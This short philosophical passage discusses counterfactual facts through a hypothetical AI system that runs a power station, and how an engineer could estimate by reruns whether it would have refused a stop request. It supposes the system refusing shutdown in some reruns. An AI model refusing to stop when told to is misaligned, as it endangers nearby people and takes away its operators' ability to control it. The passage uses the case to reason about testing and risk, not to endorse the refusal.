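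The realist does have a use for her stronger claim if nobody ever presses the button. Suppose a system runs a power station for ten years and is then retired, and nobody ever tells it to stop. She thinks there is a fact about whether it would have stopped in an emergency, and so about whether the people nearby were in danger all that time. The engineer can rerun the recorded sessions with a request to stop inserted. If the system refuses in many of them, the engineer can say that its owners relied on a defective machine and should have tested it better. If it refuses in two reruns out of a hundred, depending only on the random numbers, the engineer can say that the owners ran a risk of about 2 per cent each time they might have needed to stop it. The realist may still want to know whether it would have refused on one particular night when somebody nearly pressed the button. Unless she believes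 in counterfacts, she too has only the 2 per cent estimate.
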